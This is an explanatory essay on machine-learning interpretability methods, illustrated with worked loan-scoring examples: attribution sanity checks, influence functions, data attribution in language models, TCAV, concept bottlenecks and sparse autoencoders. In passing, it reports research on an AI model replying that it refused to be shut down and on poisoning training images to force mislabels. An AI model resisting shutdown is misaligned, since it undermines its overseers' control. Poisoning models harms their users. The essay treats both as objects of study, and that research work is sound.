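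A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds. If a method draws the same map for it as for the trained network, the map cannot show what the trained network learned or help anyone find a mistake in it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods with an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without using a model. Its outlines looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted may think it is a good reason for the label "junco", although the outline would have appeared whatever the network had learned.

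Kim, one of Adebayo's co-authors, considers the defence that an unchanging map might still show features the network could have used. In Kim's example, the maps highlight a dotted texture on scans of four organs. That seems informative if the network has labelled all four as cancer. But if it labels only two as cancer and the maps look the same, the texture can't explain the difference in labels.

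Several researchers objected to the tests themselves. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent, against an earlier paper by Adebayo and some of the same colleagues. That paper had ignored the signs of the attributions. It had also counted black pixels, whose attributions are always zero when the reference image is black. Nearly 80% of a typical image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is black, so two maps of the same digit will agree on most pixels whatever the networks have learned. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. They looked only at MNIST and said they had not shown the method to be trustworthy.

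Part of the trouble is that the formula multiplies the gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which does not depend on the weights. Even if the gradient is random noise, multiplying it by the picture gives something that looks like the picture. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that leaving out this factor cut the similarity between image maps by almost half. They then scrambled a version of the language model BERT that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and its attributions changed with or without the factor. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and researchers add up the attributions over the list to get one figure per word, so positive and negative values tend to cancel out. The 2018 result for integrated gradients therefore does not simply carry over from images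 to text.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so a correct map for the trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight the digit. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks should differ. For instance, they put two photographs side by side and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group. With an espresso next to a baboon, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso, which determined the label, and its map differed clearly from the random network's. Guided backpropagation had failed the test in 2018 but now passed, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

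A good score on the test can also be meaningless. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that random noise scores almost as well as possible on a common measure of change, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. The measure therefore favours the gradient, which tends to be noisy. They also showed that scrambling a model's layers from the output down leaves the lower layers working for a while. If those layers ignore a patch of lake, the patch should stay unimportant whatever happens above them, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When they blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation even beat the gradient and integrated gradients.

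These objections weaken the test as a way of ranking methods, but they don't undermine its basic idea. Yona and Greenfeld themselves agree that nobody should debug a model with a map that doesn't depend on that model. But the test is not hard to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made gradient times input pass by also using the gradients for the labels that the network had not chosen.

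Recent work treats the test as one diagnostic among several, and some new methods still do badly on it. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps from one method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the weights in the last three layers were randomised. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) offers a partial explanation for such cases. It examines the routes by which a method passes credit back through the network, as well as the final map. Under full randomisation, the routes differed as much as those of unrelated random networks, but some of the maps kept part of their structure. The method's calculation depended on the weights, but much of that dependence disappeared when the method reduced the result to one number per pixel, so it is of little help to someone who sees only the map.

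### An impossibility theorem

A method can pass every test of this kind and still mislead its users. People often take a positive attribution for income to mean that more income would raise the model's output, and an attribution of zero to mean that the model ignores the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither inference is safe for a large class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients.

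For example, suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone, and both give a score of −1 to someone on £20,000 and 1 to someone on £40,000. With the first person as the reference, both methods must give the second person's income an attribution of 1 − (−1) = +2 at either lender. At the first lender, the score rises steadily with income. At the second, it rises to 2 at £30,000 and then falls by one point for every further £10,000. The attributions are identical even though a small pay rise would raise the second person's score at the first lender and lower it at the second.

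The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on the reference (or its average output, if there are many references). It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would have received on its own. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

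- The input in question can vary continuously around its current value, and at least some of the reference data lies outside the small range that the user cares about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Now take any two ways the model might behave inside the range, such as rising and falling, and any rule for guessing between them from the attribution. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rule's worst-case chances of being right under each behaviour. Then

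sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 1, so no rule can guarantee better than guessing. The proof generalises the example of the two lenders. For any behaviour near the applicant, Bilodeau and colleagues can change the model elsewhere to give the attribution any value they choose.

This is a worst-case result, and real training might avoid such awkward models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, all standard, with ten networks per dataset. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, LIME and a smoothed version of the gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

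The theorem still allows some reliable ways to learn how a model responds to its inputs. If the model is linear, most methods describe it correctly. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input, because it measures the effect of such changes. A user can also skip attribution and test the model directly, by changing the input many times and watching the output. In one example with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a model's sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that its output cannot change too abruptly. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this would not work for every pixel of a photograph at once. But one or two queries would be enough to show a loan applicant how a pay rise would affect the model's output.

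The theorem shows that the conditions that define Shapley values do not justify conclusions about what happens when an input changes, which is a different question from the one Shapley values are defined to answer. Other papers have summarised the theorem too broadly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), for example, takes it to show that no attribution method satisfies intuitive requirements across broad classes of models, but Shapley values do satisfy the conditions that define them.

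*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate limit, which applies when inputs carry overlapping information. Suppose a lender records both salary and monthly bank deposits. Of two equally accurate models trained on the same records, one might rely on salary and the other on deposits. Any method of ranking the two inputs must then give different rankings for different models, misdescribe one of the models, or leave the inputs unranked. A lender that retrains its model every month could therefore give customers a different main reason each time, without its decisions getting better or worse.

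### Highlighted words

Attributions for language models raise the same problems, and the reference input is especially hard to choose because words have no natural zero. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and replacing it with a blank or a neutral word changes the comparison.

The choice of attribution method also affects which kinds of words stand out. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) took the top-ranked word in each test text for BERT and a newer model, ModernBERT, and counted how often each word type and position came up. The patterns differed between methods applied to the same model, so at least some methods have biases of their own, although it is unclear which are the most biased. If a classifier appears to rely on the opening words of a text, that may therefore reflect the attribution method rather than the classifier. Both models are small by current standards,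 and the size of the effect could well be different in large chatbots.

Such errors now matter even when nobody looks at the heatmap. *Playing the Network Backward* describes recent work that uses attributions to find the parts of a language model that retrieve information from the prompt, and to steer a model's output towards its instructions or the evidence it was given. If an attribution is wrong, these procedures may change the wrong thing.

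Readers can misjudge how important a word was to a model even when the numbers they are shown are right. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers highlighted texts in English and German and asked how important particular words had been to the model. The colours conveyed the importance directly, but irrelevant features, such as the length of a word, still influenced the answers. Adjusting the colours to correct for these errors reduced some of the distortions, as did replacing the highlighting with bar charts.

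## Training examples as the explanation

Attributions take a model's parameters as given. An applicant who asks which past borrowers led to the refusal is asking about the training data that produced those parameters. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) define a training example's influence on a prediction as how the prediction would change if the model had been trained without that example.

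A tiny model is enough to show what this involves. Suppose that y = θx, with a single parameter θ, and that the training data are the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). Least squares chooses the θ that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

θ = Σxy / Σx² = (1 + 4 + 18) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 23/14 ≈ 1.643

At x = 2 the model predicts 3.286. Without the third point, θ would be 5/5 = 1 and the prediction would be 2, so the third point raised the prediction by 1.286.

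### Similar examples and influential ones

A lender might show refused applicants the most similar past borrowers, but these aren't necessarily the ones that most affected the prediction. In the tiny model, a list of training examples ranked by similarity to x = 2 would put (2, 2) first because it has the same x. Removing (2, 2) would raise the prediction to 3.8, but that is less than half the change from removing (3, 6), which would lower it. A lender's list could even include borrowers whose records were never used in training, because similarity doesn't depend on what the model learned from.

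Koh and Liang found the same mismatch in image classifiers. One training picture of a handwritten 7 made a model less confident that another 7 was a 7. They also compared two models that correctly labelled the same photograph of a fish but had learned to do so from different examples. In the simpler model, training images had less influence the more their pixels differed from the photograph. In the other, which used a large neural network, some of the most helpful training images showed dogs.

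### Deriving the influence function

Retraining a large model without each training example in turn would take far too long. Koh and Liang therefore adapted the influence function, a technique from statistics that uses the finished model to estimate the effect of removing an example. It calculates how the model would change if the example counted very slightly more or less in training, and extrapolates from there to removing it.

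Training on n examples finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. The new parameters θ̂_ε minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the gradient of this new total must be zero as well:

∇R(θ̂_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ̂_ε) = 0

If ε is small, the parameters move only a small distance Δ. The gradient of R then changes from zero to about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Dropping terms that contain ε multiplied by Δ gives

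HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. To get the change in a prediction f, multiply by the gradient of f with respect to the parameters:

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The rightmost term, ∇L, measures how strongly the example pulls on each parameter, and it tends to be large for examples the model fits badly. H⁻¹ measures how far the parameters move in response, and Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training points. ∇f measures how much the prediction depends on the parameters that moved. Koh and Liang mostly used the loss on a test example as f, but *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence for any behaviour that varies smoothly with the parameters.

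For the tiny model, take the loss to be half the squared error. The model predicts 4.929 at the third point, where the true value is 6, so the gradient there is −3 × (6 − 4.929) = −3.214. The Hessian is a single number, (1 + 4 + 9)/3 = 14/3. The estimated change in θ is

(1/3) × (3/14) × (−3.214) = −0.230

This gives a θ of about 1.413 when the true answer is 1, and a prediction of 2.827 at x = 2 when the true answer is 2.

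The formula falls so far short because the third point has high leverage, meaning that its x value gives it an unusually large influence on the fit. In this model, an example's leverage is its share of Σx², which is 9/14, or 64%, for the third point. The formula uses the Hessian with that point included, which is much larger than the Hessian without it, so it underestimates how far the parameter moves when the point is removed. For least squares, dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage corrects the error exactly: −0.230 / (5/14) = −0.643, which takes θ from 1.643 to 1.

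| Example removed | Leverage | Change in prediction at x = 2, by retraining | Change by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.07 | +0.099 | +0.092 |
| (2, 2) | 0.29 | +0.514 | +0.367 |
| (3, 6) | 0.64 | −1.286 | −0.459 |

The formula still gets every sign right and ranks the examples correctly. It also becomes more accurate with more data. In linear regression, the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so a lender whose model has three parameters and 10,000 past borrowers could trust the formula for all but a few unusual borrowers.

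### Finding faults in the data

Marquart (2018), in *Transparent and Interpretable AI*, interviewed Percy Liang about this work for the Future of Life Institute. Liang's team hoped that understanding why models make their decisions would improve them, lead to new science, and give people explanations of actions that affect them. The team wanted it to become standard to develop and diagnose models by looking at them "through the lens of the training data". Liang was particularly concerned about outliers and data planted by an attacker, which corrupt the model and can cause wrong predictions on new inputs.

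Liang said that influence functions can track "precisely" how one training point would affect a prediction. That is too strong for outliers such as (3, 6), where the formula missed almost two-thirds of the effect. But someone looking for bad records mainly needs to know which ones to check first, and the formula can be good at that.

In one of several demonstrations, Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Only 24 patients were children under ten, and three of them had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, and the resulting model misclassified many children. Its coefficients did not reveal why, because 14 of the 127 inputs had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then calculated how much each training patient had influenced one of the wrong predictions. The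 four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. An attribution might have shown that the model was using the patient's age group, but not that it had learned about children from four cases.

Influence can also help find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped the labels on 10% of the emails used to train a spam filter, then simulated a person checking the labels a few at a time. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking at random or starting with the emails that the filter fitted worst. Highlighting words in a new email could not find these errors, because they are in the labels of the training emails.

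Koh and Liang also showed that an attacker could make a network mislabel a chosen test photograph by changing a single training image too slightly for anyone to see. This worked for 335 of the 591 test photographs they tried. The test photographs were unchanged, so a search for the fault had to start in the training data.

### Whether the estimates hold in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training reached the bottom. This is true of many linear models, but the loss of a neural network can have many low points, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. Koh and Liang tested one small network that did not meet these assumptions and still found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated and actual changes.

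Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested more networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* and got much less encouraging results. On a small dataset of flower measurements, the rank correlation between estimates and retraining was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, but 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Estimates were also worse for deeper networks, and their accuracy varied a lot with the test example. An earlier paper, *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), had also pointed out that a small change to the test input changes ∇f, and so can change which training examples look influential.

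In one of the two main replies, *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the flower experiment 50 times per setting and found no significant effect of width or depth. They suspected a flaw in the test itself. To save time, researchers usually retrain from the finished parameters instead of starting afresh. In larger networks, this could move the model away from the loss minimum it had reached, so the "true" answers may be unreliable. But correlations were still poor in the paper's own experiments with larger networks, so this reply does not show that the estimates are right.

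In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced the mismatch to five sources. Two are real errors, from the straight-line extrapolation and from approximating H⁻¹, and these were small in most networks. The other three are larger, and arise because the formula starts from the trained model, stays close to it, and does not account for training having stopped before the model converged. They conclude that the formula instead accurately estimates how the model would change if it had to fit a training example less well while keeping its other predictions much the same.

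This is a good defence of the calculation, and the new question is still useful for finding mislabelled examples. It is less useful to a borrower who wants to know what the lender would have decided without a disputed record, which is the question the method was supposed to answer. For a deep network, the answers to the two questions can be quite different.

### Which training run?

Even retraining doesn't give a single correct measure of an example's importance. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. *f-INE* (2025) found that three popular methods gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the data changed, so an example could look important in one run and unimportant in the next.

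Researchers have responded by making the question more exact in two ways. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) ask how removing an example would change the whole spread of models that training might produce. In a small regression task, removing one data point hardly moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run, so a score based on averages would have missed its effect. They also showed that influence functions arise in this setting without assuming a bowl-shaped loss, which may help explain why they work as well as they do.

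In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead hold the randomness in training fixed and predict how this particular model would have turned out with different training data. Their method differentiates through every step of training, so it does not need to assume that training reached a minimum. To test it, they removed random 1% subsets of the data, retrained the models, and compared the resulting losses with the predicted ones. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset), it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

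These results show that accurate influence estimates are possible in deep networks. But MAGIC still extrapolates in a straight line, and for the three-point model it would give the same −0.230. Random subsets are an easier test than a single outlier. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and standard training often doesn't. According to a follow-up, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), each calculation takes about as much computation as training the model. One calculation covers all the training examples, but only for one prediction.

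An applicant refused a loan would want to know which training examples influenced the model that refused them, while a lender deciding whether to delete some old records and retrain would learn more from the range of models that training could produce.

### Influence in large language models

For a language model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues replaced it with EK-FAC, an approximation that takes far less computation, and applied the method to models of up to that size. One test case was a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about subjects like colonial bishops.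 For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a story in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Larger models seemed to draw on training text related in meaning, though a passage's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order.

Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many passages, so a list of the ten most influential may account for little of what the model learned. Repetition makes this problem worse, because each copy of an example looks fairly unimportant while the others are still there. If the point (3, 6) appears twice in the three-point dataset, removing one copy lowers θ from 1.783 to 1.643, but removing both lowers it to 1. Similarly, when a fact appears on thousands of web pages, it could be that no single page is influential.

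Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training data and did not check their results by retraining. Later tests have been more controlled. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They kept the cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences were among those withheld from the other model. The share reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but was 30% for words like "himself" and at most 35% for facts.

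Some of the apparent misses were probably relevant, since "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Relevance is harder to judge for facts. For a model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris but not France. These sentences may have helped the model guess the right answer, but a reader wouldn't accept them as the source of that answer.

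Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed much of this ambiguity in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, a standard search formula that looks for shared words and doesn't use the model, did well throughout.

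Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. Language models learn to predict text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the usual loss is −log p, and its gradient contains the factor 1 − p. When p is 0.99, this factor is only 0.01, so the words that state a well-learned fact contribute little to the gradient. Averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further. Yu and colleagues switched to the loss −log[p/(1 − p)], which removes the factor, and scored each document by its strongest few tokens. These changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

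They also tested the new loss on an existing set of facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. Accuracy fell by 40% with TRAK's new ranking, compared with 8% before. This test gives better evidence than finding documents that look right, because it measures how the deleted text affected the model's accuracy.

The method has improved, but a high score from a standard tool is still weak evidence that a training example caused the model's output. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could abuse these methods by picking whichever one supports the claim they want to make about the data. A developer in a copyright dispute would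 have reason to prefer a method that spreads credit thinly across many training examples.

### Tracing matching text

Some tools look for training text that matches a model's output, without testing whether that text caused it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues, including Koh, built one called *OLMoTrace* (2025) for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. It finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longer and rarer ones, and shows the documents that contain them. Searching the 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds because the system has sorted them in advance. In one story written by an OLMo model, OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits.

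Liu and colleagues state that users should not interpret the matches as causes of the output. The model might have written the same phrase without that piece of fan fiction if the phrase, or something like it, appeared elsewhere in the training data. The lack of a match doesn't rule out influence either, because text can influence a model without appearing in its answer. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code often stopped OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first, except in very short snippets.

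Matching text is good evidence that a model's words already existed in its training data, which may be enough for someone checking a quotation or looking for copied passages. The most direct test of whether a document caused an answer is still to remove it, along with any others that contain the same information, and train the model again. Researchers can afford to do this for small models and for fine-tuning, but not for the main training run of a large model. Claims about which documents caused a large model's answers therefore rest mostly on estimates that nobody has checked by retraining.

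## Concepts as the explanation

The refused applicant might also be asking whether the lender's model relies on something like "financial strain". Attributions and influential records do not answer this, because they describe the model in terms of fields, pixels, words or past cases. If the lender scores applicants on 200 bank-account variables, an attribution is a list of 200 numbers, many of them small. An applicant would probably learn more from hearing that the model detected signs of financial strain and gave them heavy weight.

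The problem is clearer with images, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that judges whether the person in a photograph is a doctor. Someone checking the classifier may want to know whether the person being a woman affects the result. That property can be spread over the whole picture, so no set of highlighted pixels represents it.

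### Encoded, used and understood

"The model relies on financial strain" combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- The model encodes the concept, meaning that someone can read it from the internal states.
- The model uses the concept, so changing that part of the internal states would change the output.
- People understand the label in the same way. An applicant who reads "financial strain" thinks of roughly the cases that the label picks out in the model.

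Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the internal states. Suppose a lender's network computes two internal values, h₁, which tracks income, and h₂, which counts recent overdrafts, and then outputs the score s = 3h₁. A probe could predict financial strain accurately from h₂. But h₂ has no effect on the score, so the lender would refuse the same people if someone set h₂ to zero.

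*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a more extreme case, in which a probe on a version of BERT with random weights could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its internal states presumably still carried traces of the words, which the probe learned to associate with sentiment.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

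Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to test whether a model uses a concept. To find out whether an image classifier's "zebra" output depends on stripes, a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The pictures can be new, and the network need not have been trained to recognise stripes. The user runs both sets through the network and records the internal states at one layer. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary between the two groups of states. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

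The next step measures how the zebra output h would respond if the internal state for a zebra picture x moved slightly in that direction. This is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

Take a layer with only two internal values and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one picture is (2, −1), then

S = (2 × 0.6) + (−1 × 0.8) = 0.4

and a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra output. If the gradient for another picture is (1, −1), then S = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the same step lowers it.

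The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 out of 100 pictures, the score is 0.8. The score covers a whole class, whereas someone using saliency maps has to look at one picture at a time. But it ignores the size of S, so a derivative of 0.0004 counts as much as one of 0.4.

A set of random pictures also produces a direction, and that direction can get a high score. If all the zebra pictures have similar gradients, the derivative along a meaningless direction will tend to be positive for nearly all of them or for hardly any. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They keep a concept only if a statistical test shows that its average score differs from 0.5, the value they would expect from a meaningless concept. In one widely used network, "dotted" got a high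 score for zebras at one layer, but this test eliminated it.

Many results were what a person would hope for, such as "red" mattering for fire engines. Others exposed biases, such as "female" being relevant to the class "apron". Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades eye damage from diabetes. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and for the mild grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the moderate grade. A doctor who saw this wanted to tell the model to give that type of aneurysm less weight.

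For a stricter test, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. The captions were always right for one network and less reliable for the others. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network depended on the image, and TCAV scores followed that closely. Fifty crowdworkers looked at saliency maps for some of the same networks and judged whether the image or the caption was more important. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Kim and colleagues did not test how well people could make the same judgment from TCAV scores, so the comparison is between the scores themselves and people's reading of saliency maps.

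TCAV gives better evidence of use than a probe does, but the direction may not represent the concept it is labeled with. The earlier network with the score s = 3h₁ ignores overdrafts. If the examples of strained applicants also have low incomes, the linear classifier might find the direction (−0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the score is (3, 0) for everyone, so the derivative along this direction is always −1.8. The test would suggest that strain lowers the score, although the network responds only to income. Repeating the test with other random applicants would not help, because the strained examples would still have low incomes.

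Kim and colleagues found something similar when they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO". The top three were pinstripes. They suggest using such rankings to look for biases in the example pictures.

### The examples that define a concept

A probe dataset is a collection of pictures with concept labels, and few large ones exist. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters by using two, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

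The explanations differed a great deal between the two datasets. One simple method predicts the network's output from the concepts present in a picture. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. With Pascal, "dog" was also among the top concepts for cornfields. Another method, which labels individual units of the network, gave very different labels to 60 of 123 units depending on the dataset. It labelled one of them a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

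For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the concept directions from the two datasets for 32 concepts. Both sets of directions separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it reasonably well. But the average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was only about 0.08, so they were close to perpendicular. This could change a TCAV score, as a two-dimensional example shows. The directions (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) are perpendicular. For the gradient (1, −1), the first gives a derivative of 1.4 and the second gives −0.2, so the same picture would count for the concept with one dataset and against it with the other.

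They suspect the cause is what else the pictures contain. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures but 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. They advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, though they admit that too few datasets exist for this to be easy.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether networks recognise concepts first and infer the class from them, as many concept explanations suggest. If screen doors are harder to recognise than bathrooms, it is hard to believe that a network follows the reasoning "It is a bathroom because it has a toilet and a screen door". They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept and scored them with a measure of precision that adjusts for how common the concept is. In the collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. In a collection of bird pictures,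 it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

Bathrooms scored 43.3%, and the top five concepts in one method's explanation all scored lower, from 39.9% for toilets down to 9.6% for screen doors. Some explanations do start from an easier concept. Pastures scored 19.2%, for example, while their top concept, cows, scored 63.7%. The concept classifiers used the internal states of a different network, and poor labels in the probe datasets may account for some of the low scores. Still, an explanation that lists "screen door" as a reason for "bathroom" probably reflects a correlation in the pictures rather than a step in the network's computation.

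### Concept bottleneck models

Designers can build concepts into a network instead of searching for them after training. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines a concept bottleneck model as one that first predicts a set of concepts from the input, then computes its final output from those predictions alone. A lender's model might turn 200 bank-account variables into scores for "financial strain", "stable income" and a few other concepts, then use only those scores to approve or reject a loan. Training it requires past cases with labels for both the concepts and the outcomes.

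This seems to settle whether the model uses its concepts, since it has nothing else to use. A loan officer who knows that an applicant isn't under financial strain can also correct the model's "financial strain" score and see the resulting decision. But both benefits depend on that score containing only information about financial strain. Researchers call any other information in it leakage.

Suppose that the four kinds of applicant below are equally common:

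| Under financial strain? | Model's "strain" score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.91 | Defaults |
| Yes | 0.83 | Repays |
| No | 0.17 | Defaults |
| No | 0.09 | Repays |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the concept predictor's scores are perfectly accurate. Financial strain has no connection with default in these data, yet the second stage of the model can predict every default from the decimals of the scores. The lender could then tell a refused applicant that the reason was financial strain.

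*CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for bottleneck models, measures this by comparing how much the predicted concept ĉ and the true concept c reveal about the label y:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the table, H(y) is 1 bit. The predicted score removes all of that uncertainty and true strain removes none, so leakage is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum.

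*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the team helps it predict "male". This leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model perform worse. Information can also leak between concepts, so that a score for "stable income" includes information about strain. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a separate measure for leakage between concepts.

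Passing on only yes or no for each concept reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* reports. It would remove the leakage in the table, but a model could, for example, learn to answer "yes" for a few unstrained applicants who are likely to default. Some designers instead add a side route from the input to the final stage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing concept-based models to rely on the bottleneck alone can make them much less accurate. However, a design with a side route no longer guarantees that the concepts determined the output.

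*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage without information theory, by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the pictures, so a model that works only through its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. The paper's proposed design showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier design, whose final stage uses continuous concept scores, leaked strongly. A bottleneck can therefore restrict a model to its concepts, but a buyer would want to see a test like this one as well as the diagram of the model.

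### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV and bottleneck models both need someone to name the concepts first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions in a network's internal states before anyone has named them. One reason to look for directions instead of studying single units is that many units in a language model respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with others.

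An SAE is a small second network that learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, … and rebuilds each internal state x from a few of them:

x ≈ x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant and the amounts z are mostly zero. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first part penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises using large amounts of many directions. Suppose the list contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with b = 0. The state (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 of the first direction plus 1.6 of the second, which gives a penalty of 2.8λ. It also equals 2 of the third direction alone, which gives a penalty of 2λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the total loss is lower for the one with a single active feature.

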